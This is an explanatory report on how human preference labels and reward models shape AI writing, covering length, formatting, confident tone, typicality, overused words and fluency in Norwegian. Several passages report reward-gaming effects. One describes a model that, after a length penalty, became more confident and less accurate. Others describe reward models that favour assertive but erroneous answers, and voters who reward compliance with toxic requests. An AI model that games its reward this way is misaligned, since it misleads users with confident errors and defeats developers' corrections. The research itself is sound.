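| Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | PRISM | −8 |
| Refusing the request | Arena | −31 |
| Going along with violent or illegal requests | HH-RLHF | −14 |

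People tend to prefer answers with flippant jokes on Reddit and Arena but not in HH-RLHF. An informal tone also helps an answer on Arena, but in PRISM it has the largest negative effect of any general feature the team compared. Developers often combine several datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture may learn an average preference that matches none of them. This is a particular problem for style, because the right tone depends on the setting. A joke that suits a Reddit thread could be out of place in a reply about abortion, which PRISM's annotators often discussed.

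Arena voters often chose an answer that complied with a toxic request over one that refused. A reward model trained on their votes picked the safe answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing would get 25%. When Movva's team reversed the 1,000 labels most affected by this preference, the model's safety score rose to 46.2% and its performance in other areas did not drop.

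Expressed preferences can also be misleading. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The answers often brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, for example when someone asked for help building a website. A reward model could learn to penalise the topic everywhere. It could also overgeneralise the even stronger preference for lists over narrative prose. People who want practical suggestions may well prefer a list, but that is little evidence of how they would like a story or an essay to be written.

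### Length and formatting

Movva's team controlled for length because it would otherwise have obscured other features. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until the text became repetitive. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimated how much individual users care about various features when accuracy is held constant, and found that only 9% of users preferred shorter answers.

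Users disagree much more about formatting. For a user with average tastes, adding a table to an otherwise identical answer gives it a 54% chance of winning, yet 42% of users prefer the answer without one, and 46% dislike emoji. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, though annotators overall strongly prefer lists. A standard reward model gives an answer the same score for every user, so it can't satisfy both the users who like a format and those who don't.

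Length and formatting are also hard to separate, as accuracy and fluency were in the example where the accurate answer was always the fluent one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed comparison site, notes that longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. But voters do not always choose the longer or more formatted answer. To build a test for reward models, *BiasReducer* (2026) collected Arena votes in which the losing answer was at least 30% longer than the winner and had at least as much formatting.

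These preferences may be reasonable, since a longer answer may contain more useful information and a table can make a comparison easier to follow. But length and tables have little to do with how good the prose is, and a general preference for length works against concision, which is part of good prose.

### Accuracy and the appearance of accuracy

Movva's study can't show whether labels reward accuracy. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The best evidence on this question comes from experiments in which researchers controlled or checked the errors.

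In Hosking's regression, six of the ten kinds of error lowered the overall ratings. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. These effects reflect only the errors that crowdworkers noticed.

A second experiment tested whether a confident tone hides errors. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either cautiously, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves as a benchmark. Leaving out refusals, the share of answers with factual errors was as follows:

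| Instruction to the model | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were also strongly correlated (0.68). Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't prove that a confident tone caused the higher ratings. But a reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to reward confidence.

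Wu and Aji (2023) compared factual errors with language errors directly in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, varying in length and in factual, spelling and grammatical errors, and edited them by hand where necessary. One answer with major factual errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. One with grammatical errors gave sensible advice in broken English, such as "get with plenty sleep". Crowdworkers judged all 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200.

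Wu and Aji reported the results as Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. The ratings imply the following scores for a correct answer of about 100 words against three rivals, with a tie counting as half a win:

| Rival answer | Score with crowdworkers | Score with the educated group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% |
| Same length, with grammatical errors | 61% | 58% |
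| Same length, with several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |

The educated group clearly put accuracy ahead of grammar, whereas crowdworkers penalised major factual errors about as much as grammatical ones, and short answers more than either. The educated group's sample was small, with as few as 28 comparisons for some versions, but the gap between 58% and 83% is large.

People also find it hard to judge these qualities separately. When Wu and Aji asked for a rating of language alone, the educated group rated well-written answers with major factual errors about the same as correct answers with bad grammar (1010 and 992). Hosking's crowdworkers reported more factual errors in an answer when it appeared next to the wrong prompt, although the prompt had no bearing on whether the answer's claims were true. An overall impression seems to affect ratings of specific qualities, and this may also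 have happened in HelpSteer2.

Both experiments used models from 2023, whose mistakes were often easy to spot. Newer models make fewer basic errors, but those that remain may be harder to notice. In a small check of 50 conversations, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found 12 answers with factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or made-up books attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up.

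Most users seem to value accuracy to some extent. *The Value of Personalization* estimates that only 16% give it no weight. However, the study's accuracy scores may contain mistakes, especially on answers that are hard to grade.

Preference labels therefore reward both accuracy and the appearance of it, and the balance depends on who labels. Labels from NVIDIA's annotators, who were given instructions and included some specialists, probably favour accuracy more than casual votes do. Instructions can also help, as Hosking's crowdworkers gave overall ratings that matched the errors more closely when they had checked for errors first.

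The evidence on language is narrower, because these experiments compared factual errors with broken grammar and did not test how people weigh a factual error against dull prose. Wu and Aji dropped the writing and role-play questions from their initial set because judgements of creative writing are subjective.

### What reward models learn from the labels

A reward model can turn a mild preference in the labels into a strong one. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment with 71,600 pairs. The researchers added roughly 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which a version with bold text beat an otherwise equivalent one without it, and roughly 1,000 pairs (1.4%) in which a version with a list beat one without. The resulting reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

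These pairs had such a large effect partly because the two answers in each pair differed in hardly anything but bold text. In principle, a modest number of pairs whose answers differ only in prose quality could be similarly effective, although bold text is much easier for a model to recognise than good prose.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five surface features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had a language model write two answers to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. In one jargon pair, the plain version mentioned exercise and healthy blood pressure, while the other used the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models.

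Across the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random. The conflict was greatest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%. It was lowest for structure, at about 15%, because people also usually preferred the structured version. The measure may exaggerate the conflict somewhat, because annotators could declare a tie and the formula groups ties with votes against the altered answer.

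The team then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, a mixture of several datasets in which not all labels came from people. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. In the constructed pairs, the five features had a slightly negative average correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with the reward models' choices (+0.36). For jargon at least, training seems to have turned a weak pattern in the data into a preference that people did not share.

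To see how training on such preferences affects a language model, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze two of Google's Gemma 2 models and trained only a small add-on that could strengthen or weaken features inside them. Like Movva's team, they obtained the features with a sparse autoencoder, but they applied it to the models' internal activity. An AI classifier then sorted the features. "Style" features covered formatting, lists and punctuation, not prose quality. "Alignment" features covered concepts such as honesty, safety and ethics.

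Preference training increased the use of style features and reduced the use of alignment features. In the smaller model, style features rose from 19% to about 50% of active features, while alignment features fell from 23% to 13%. In the larger model, style features rose from 12% to 42%, and alignment features fell from 19% to 9%. Style features also accounted for more of the training progress. In the smaller model, blocking the add-on's changes to style features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while blocking its changes to alignment features raised it only to 2.63. The gap was smaller in the larger model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 when style changes were blocked and to 2.67 when alignment changes were blocked.

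This is limited evidence about human preferences, because Ferrao and colleagues used UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI models. The add-on also badly damaged the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. It also no longer solved any of the mathematics problems in another test, while a conventionally tuned version of the same model solved 78%. The experiment shows that changing presentation can satisfy much of the training objective, but not that ordinary preference training relies on presentation to the same extent.

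### What happens after a correction

Developers can try to remove an unwanted preference by adding training pairs that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, so that the answer with the feature lost. After further training on these pairs, reward models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, with almost no change in RewardBench scores.

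The individual results vary widely around the average. The conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the correction, the reward models favored structure about as much as people did, so training them to penalize it made them less accurate at predicting human choices.

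Some reward models also overcorrect for length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics answers, which a writer can pad without making them wrong. An older reward model favoured the wordy versions, but some of the best current ones penalised them.

Even a correction that works as intended can cause a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length:

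new reward = original reward − λ × number of tokens / 100

A token is a word or part of a word, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at zero, the model's confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. With a penalty, its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Length and confidence both helped answers score well, so when the penalty lowered the scores of longer answers, training increased confidence instead.

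Developers can easily miss this side effect because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, and the effect appears only when they train a language model with it. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out such a side effect. They recommend also measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the answers that the corrected reward leads a model to produce. A developer who also wanted to protect prose quality would need a way to measure it.

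## Tests of whether preference models recognise good prose

Researchers can test whether a reward model recognises good prose by giving it pairs of correct answers and checking whether it prefers the one that trained readers thought better written. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built one such test, WritingPreferenceBench, in *Beyond Correctness*. It has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, and comes from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's owner, and M-A-P, a non-profit research community.

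Conventional reward models, which output only a score, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average. AI judges, here general-purpose models prompted to pick the better text, agreed 53.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Reward models can reach 95% on RewardBench, where the losing answer often contains an error, so Ying's team concludes that reward models have mainly learned to detect errors. The results suggest this, but the published figures have several problems.

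### How WritingPreferenceBench works

Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks for 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fantasy stories to slogans and product manuals. An AI model expanded the outlines into full prompts, which the instructors checked. One prompt was for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models wrote five answers to each prompt. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the answers because they contained serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the prompt.

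Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, completed eight hours of training and scored answers on this scale:

- **3:** creative and stylish enough to publish
- **2:** competent but predictable
- **1:** formulaic, for example with a subheading on every paragraph, or awkwardly worded
- **0:** incoherent or off-topic

The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favoured the same answer, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

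The agreement rule is a weak filter. When three people each choose between two answers, at least two always agree, so the rule only removes pairs on which some annotators gave both answers the same score. The team measured agreement during training but did not publish the figure, so it is unknown how well a human reader would do on this test.

The pairs are also less closely matched than the paper's summary implies. In English, the preferred answers average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of that gap, but the medians also differ (962 and 792 words). A reward model corrected for length bias could therefore score lower on this test for reasons unrelated to prose. The annotators also considered structure, plot, adherence to the prompt and, for non-fiction, accuracy, so a high score reflects good writing in a broad sense, not just good prose.

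### What the scores show

The table gives accuracy for all seven reward models and some of the fourteen AI judges. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Type | Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | AceMath-7B | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| Conventional reward model | RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Conventional reward model | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
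| Conventional reward model | Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Generative reward model | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Generative reward model | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Generative reward model | RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| AI judge | Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| AI judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| AI judge | OpenAI o3 | 48.1% | 42.0% |

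The 81.8% that the paper's summary gives for generative reward models is the score of one model in one language. The three generative models average 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. One conventional model, RM-Mistral-7B, did as well in English as the second-best generative model. Writing out the reasoning may help, but it can't fully explain the generative models' scores, because AI judges built for long reasoning did no better than other AI judges. It is unclear why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did so much better than the other two generative models.

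At least one row of the table is probably wrong. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other, which is very unlikely for two separately trained models of different sizes. AceMath was built to grade mathematics, so it is an odd representative of reward models in general. Without it, the conventional models average 54% in English.

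The models' average score was near chance, but several models did clearly better than guessing, which on 1,200 pairs would almost always give a score between 47% and 53%. In Chinese, o3 did clearly worse than guessing, so it tended to prefer the answers that annotators had rejected.

Ying and colleagues emphasise how widely a model's accuracy varies between genres, but some genres have very few pairs. The Chinese poetry scores are nearly all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests about 11 pairs, so AceMath's 18.2% there would be two correct choices out of 11. There seem to be only about 23 pairs of English scripts, but thirteen of the fourteen AI judges scored below 50% on them. Models choosing at random would not fall below 50% so consistently, so the judges seem to share preferences about scripts that differ from the annotators'.

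### Newer judges

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones in June 2026 on LongJudgeBench, which covers several kinds of long text. The creative-writing part of LongJudgeBench reuses 263 labelled pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, so any problems with those labels also affect its results.

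Across eight judge set-ups, accuracy on the writing pairs ranged from 51% to 64% and averaged 58%. GPT-5.2 scored 53% and Kimi-K2.6 scored 56%. Qwen3-32B, a smaller and older model, scored highest. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so the ranking is unreliable. Giving the judges a rubric, a written list of criteria, barely changed the average, although it raised GPT-5.2's score to 57%. Rubrics helped more with research reports, whose requirements are easier to write down than what makes a story good. They raised average accuracy on one set of reports from 55% to 71%.

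Chen and colleagues showed every pair in both orders. Kimi-K2.6 changed its choice in 11% of pairs when the order changed, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62%. A judge that changes its choice is right once and wrong once on that pair, which pulls its score towards 50%. With those pairs excluded, DeepSeek matched the annotators on roughly 72% of its remaining pairs, of which there were about 100, and Kimi on 57% of its own. DeepSeek may be able to tell good writing from bad in the clearer cases, while its choices in the rest depend on position.

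Neither test includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. LongJudgeBench also did not retest the reward models, so the 81.8% result still lacks independent confirmation.

An AI judge can also pick the right story for reasons that no human reader gave. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) had annotators list their separate reasons for choosing between creative texts, then checked how many of those reasons an AI judge also listed. The judge listed about 24% of them. The figure fell to 17% after training that rewarded only correct verdicts, and was 25% after training that also rewarded matching human reasons.

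A language model tuned with the judge trained on reasons scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, compared with 62% for one tuned with the judge trained only on verdicts. The Alibaba team attributes the higher score to closer checking of requirements in the prompts, such as word limits and required story elements, so much of the improvement may be better instruction following.

### Expert and lay readers

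The results so far take the annotators' choices as the standard. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) tested how much that standard depends on who the readers are. Twenty-eight writers, nearly all students or graduates of creative-writing master's programmes, wrote passages of 200–450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content.

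In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. The same 28 writers and 131 college-educated lay readers from the US and UK then judged pairs of texts without knowing which one a person had written. The writers never judged their own work. Three writers or five lay readers judged each pair, and the table shows how often the majority chose the human text.

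| Readers and question | Against prompted models | Against fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: better writing | 82.7% | 37.8% |
| Lay readers: better writing | 44.0% | 31.1% |
| Experts: closer to the author's style | 72.0% | 18.9% |
| Lay readers: closer to the author's style | 52.7% | 20.0% |

Lay readers clearly preferred the AI text only after fine-tuning, when the experts did too. For the prompted models, their preferences split 56% to 44% over 150 pairs, which could easily be chance and which the paper itself describes in one place as no clear preference. The paper's summary overstates this result by saying that lay readers consistently preferred AI writing.

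Experts also agreed with one another more than lay readers did. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement about writing quality was 0.41–0.67 among experts and 0.07–0.22 among lay readers. If choices were split about evenly, two lay readers would have picked the same passage only 54–61% of the time.

Their written explanations suggest why. Lay readers tended to praise a passage because it "flows well" or was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although Wallace was known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images worked, and they more often quoted the lines they meant. But after learning that a passage they had preferred came from an AI model, one expert admitted to having looked mainly for readability.

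A reward model trained on these labels would learn these differences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the expert majorities correspond to a reward about 1.6 points higher for human text than for the prompted models' text, and the lay majorities to a reward about 0.2 points lower. Tuning a language model on the expert labels would therefore move it away from its default style, while tuning it on the lay labels would do little to change that style.

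A few trained readers therefore give a developer more information about prose quality than the same number of untrained ones, leaving aside the cost of hiring them. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned model's passages, so expert labels need not produce writing that only experts enjoy. But if the goal is a clear email or a set of instructions, lay readers' preference for text that is easy to follow may be what the developer should measure.

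The study's passages were short and imitated existing authors, so they provide little evidence about plot or about finding an original voice. All the experts lived in the US and nearly all had similar training, so they may have agreed more than other skilled readers would. The prompted models are now old, and newer ones might do better against the same writers.

### From a liking for the familiar to stale prose

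Preference labels might make prose worse in at least two ways. The first starts with a general liking for familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge material they can process easily as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting pattern in preference data typicality bias and describe it with a formula:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model)

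The base model is the language model after pretraining only, so the probability it assigns to a text roughly measures how typical that text is. If α is above zero, annotators favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

The researchers estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in the original HelpSteer dataset, using only pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model they used to measure typicality.

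The second step of the argument concerns what RLHF does with such a bias. Combining this reward with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by β, gives:

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality / β)

Suppose a base model produces one of two equally good jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the more typical joke's share rises to 69%. If α is four times β, it rises to 88%. The effect is strongest when many answers are equally good, as often happens in creative writing, because typicality then determines which one is favoured. In an example from the paper, a model was asked for a joke about coffee five times and gave the same one each time.

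The formula is sound, but the estimate of α has a weakness. Two answers can be equally correct and still differ in fluency. The original HelpSteer answers varied noticeably in coherence, and garbled sentences are also improbable. Some of the apparent preference for typical text may therefore be a reasonable dislike of bad text. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so the values 0.57 and 0.65 can't be put directly into the exponent.

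Zhang and colleagues also found that tuned models can still produce much of the variety they had before tuning. When asked for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, the models produced creative writing that was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, though more varied writing isn't necessarily better.

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's writing more predictable before preference labels are used. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training and had each version write short stories. They then used an unrelated model to measure how surprising each word was. Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising after supervised fine-tuning and 24.0% less surprising after preference training. For OLMo-2, the drops were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, preference training did not make the stories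 any more predictable than supervised fine-tuning already had.

On a second measure, however, each family's fully trained model predicted its own family's stories better when they were written after preference training than before. Preference training may therefore have made the writing more characteristic of that model without making it more predictable to models outside the family.

Training did little to make the models favour predictable stories when they acted as judges, which is evidence against the idea that a reward model built on such a model would automatically favour them. But when Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which was "more creative", a story or the same words in scrambled order, one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Every version passed this check when asked which was "better".

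Other studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that Liu found supervised fine-tuning preserved variety while direct preference optimization reduced it. Liu's study used factual questions, and training may affect variety in stories differently. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data.

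Models may copy some stock material from their training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pattern of stories involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of a single open model. If such examples cause the pattern, better preference labels might make it less common but would not remove the cause.

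### "Delve" and other overused words

The second proposed route is narrower. Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that it overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human feedback could be the cause.

In one test, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before tuning and one from after, were given the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and wrote the rest. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 0.6 and 4 for the base version. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of those more often than the human authors had.

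This comparison can't show which stage of tuning was responsible, so Juzek and Ward ran an experiment that imitated preference labelling. They had the tuned Llama write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many more of the overused words. They recruited 400 participants, mainly from African countries where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators in the Global South. In the 4,039 choices left after excluding careless responses, participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

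This evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made as many as 20 of them and all the choices concerned the same 30 pairs. A second analysis accounts for this, but it tests whether the 52.4% differs from zero, not from the 50% expected from an even split. Its results imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 50% is within the usual margin of error.

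Even a small preference, if it is real, could be a cause, since reward models also magnified weak patterns involving bold text and jargon. But the best-known words don't fit this explanation well. Participants preferred the version with more overused words 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. Juzek and Ward report that readers also disliked "delve" in their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), which had 201 participants in India. Perhaps these readers had already learned to associate such words with AI, which annotators working before 2023 would have had no reason to do.

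Juzek and Ward suggest that annotators skimming unfamiliar text might treat certain words as a sign of quality. The words might also appeal more to younger people or to speakers of particular varieties of English. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. If skimming is the cause, giving annotators more time could help. But if the words are normal in the annotators' own English, the disagreement is about which variety of English a model should write.

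### Whether there is a single standard

Two careful readers can disagree about prose without either being wrong, because one may love long, ornate sentences and the other prefer plain ones. When the Alibaba team collected 350 creative-writing comparisons with three annotators each, it discarded those on which annotators disagreed and had 207 left. The discarded 41% may include careless labels, but many probably reflect differences in taste.

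People may also have no settled preference until someone asks for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when each answer has its own strengths, annotators form a judgement on the spot from whichever quality they happen to notice. Annotators may also interpret broad terms such as "helpful" differently, and presumably "well written" too.

Asking the same annotators to repeat their comparisons a month later would help to separate these possibilities. If they disagree with each other but make the same choices again, their tastes differ, and a reward model that takes the reader into account could learn from the labels. If they also contradict themselves, the labels are mostly noise, and more labels from them would add little.

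Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts agreed much more often than chance, and sometimes for the same reason, which suggests that judgements of prose aren't purely personal. In one pair of passages imitating the French writer Annie Ernaux, two experts separately criticised the same passage for explaining too much. Similar training may account for some of this agreement, but it also shows that readers can learn a shared standard. A developer could choose such a standard for a particular kind of writing and audience, and recruit annotators who know it.

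When preference data mixes readers with opposite tastes, their labels on ornate and plain prose cancel out. Any small preference they share, such as a liking for familiar phrases or longer answers, then decides which text gets the higher score.

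## Fluency in other languages and dialects

Most current models write fluent English, so preference labels that don't account for fluency do little visible harm in English. In HelpSteer2, coherence scores were already so close to the maximum that they could hardly affect which answer won. A model trained on much less Norwegian or Marathi may still make grammatical mistakes or write sentences that no native speaker would. Preference data could help correct these problems, but most of it is in English, and much of the rest was machine-translated from English.

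### What exists in other languages

Wang and colleagues compared NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference with eight earlier general-purpose preference datasets, of which only OpenAssistant covered languages other than English. HelpSteer3-Preference adds 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages, in proportion to their use on ShareGPT. Chinese makes up 30% of these comparisons, while Indonesian, the smallest group, has about 170. Hindi, Arabic and all African languages are missing.

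The guidelines for these comparisons are most specific about answering in the right language. If someone writes in Chinese, an answer in English loses two points for clarity and an answer in Japanese loses four. These penalties address a serious failure, but they don't cover an answer that is entirely in Chinese and still reads like a translation. Preferences were milder in this part of the dataset, with most labels close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have been easier, or that the contractor that supplied annotators for the rest of the dataset may have trained them to give stronger judgements.

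Developers can get more data by translating English pairs. The label may still be correct after translation, since a wrong date is still wrong in Hindi. But both answers now contain the translator's habits, so the pair holds little information about which phrasing a native speaker would prefer. In Movva and colleagues' terms, fluency is no longer measurable. Tests of reward models can have the same weakness. M-RewardBench covers 23 languages, but its prompts and answers are translations, so a high score mainly shows that a reward model can judge translated text.

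Translation can also lose local context. *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a small herb to plant in the backyard. An answer based on English data might suggest thyme or rosemary, but many Indian users would expect holy basil or curry leaves. The team, at the Indian company Krutrim AI, built 100,000 preference examples in ten Indian languages by translating English text and having people edit the results. The editors corrected grammar and awkward phrasing, and could replace Western references with Indian ones.

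### Translationese

Linguists use the term "translationese" for unnatural phrasing that translators carry over from the original language. Even professional human translators produce it. The Norwegian phrase "på en natt i mai" copies the English "on a night in May" word for word, although Norwegian doesn't need the "på". English sentences often begin like "First held in 1956, the contest is...", a construction that breaks no clear rule in Norwegian but sounds very odd. An annotator checking facts would have no reason to object to either phrasing.

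Models seem to pick up unidiomatic phrasing quickly from machine-translated text. In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, Kunz (2026) tested models as they trained on Swedish, using pairs of sentences, some of which differed only in how idiomatic they were. The models were slow to acquire a preference for idiomatic Swedish and lost it quickly when fine-tuned on machine-translated text.

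### A fluent model from a judge that is not fluent

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, looked for a way to avoid translated answers altogether. They worked on Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, for which nobody had published a set of example answers written by native speakers. Their method has three stages:

1. Start with a base model that already writes fluent Norwegian. The team used NorMistral 11B, a version of the multilingual model Mistral Nemo with further pretraining on Norwegian text.
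2. Fine-tune it briefly on 1,000 English conversations, so that it learns to answer requests without forgetting its Norwegian.
3. Use reinforcement learning in Norwegian. At each step, the model writes eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and an AI judge scores every answer from 1 to 10.

The prompts in the third stage were machine translations, but the model trained only on answers it had written itself. The judge was the standard chat version of Mistral Nemo, whose own Norwegian is poor. Its instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning, conciseness and ease of reading, but not whether the Norwegian was grammatical or natural. They also capped the score for answers in English at 2 points.

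The training algorithm compares each answer with the other seven:

advantage = (score − average score of the eight answers) / standard deviation of the eight scores

If the judge gives four answers a 6 and four an 8, their advantages are about −1 and +1. Training then makes the answers that scored 8 more probable and those that scored 6 less probable, subject to the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

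For comparison, the team trained a second model from the same starting point to imitate translations of human-written English answers. These answers came from the dataset that supplied the prompts for reinforcement learning. Five native speakers compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, with instructions to judge only fluency and ignore accuracy, originality and length. The model trained by reinforcement learning won about half the comparisons, tied about a third and lost about one in six, for a score of 67.5% with a tie counted as half a win. Against Mistral Nemo, which had judged its answers during training, it scored 91.8%.

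It worked because all eight answers came from a model that already wrote natural Norwegian. Even if a judge with poor Norwegian chose an answer for its content, that answer would still be fluent. A model trained to imitate a translated answer, however, has to learn every word of it, including the unnecessary "på".

To test more judges cheaply, Samuel and colleagues built a reward model just for fluency. Some of its training pairs consisted of a sentence by a language learner and a corrected version. Others consisted of a good Norwegian sentence and a version that a program had translated into English and back. The better sentence in each pair was known in advance, so nobody had to compare them. On pairs with a clear winner, the fluency model agreed with the native speakers' consensus 85.5% of the time, slightly more often than the individual annotators did (83.2%).

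The team then repeated the reinforcement learning with eight different judges. The table shows five of them, with fluency scores out of 100.

| Judge | Fluency of the judge | Fluency of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 |

Across all eight, the judge's fluency had almost no correlation with the trained model's fluency (0.07). The fluency model was built on NorMistral, so it might favour text from other versions of NorMistral, but the human comparisons support the main result.

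### What the method needs

The model has to be fluent before reinforcement learning starts. Samuel and colleagues conclude that their training preserves fluency but can't teach it, at least without a reward for fluency. Scores did rise from 87.5 to about 93 in the first 50 steps, but mainly because the model stopped answering some prompts in English. A language with too little text for good pretraining therefore needs another solution.

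The judge also has to understand the language, even if it writes it badly. All eight judges correctly answered at least 86% of the questions on a Norwegian reading test, so the experiment can't show what happens with a judge that often misunderstands what it reads.

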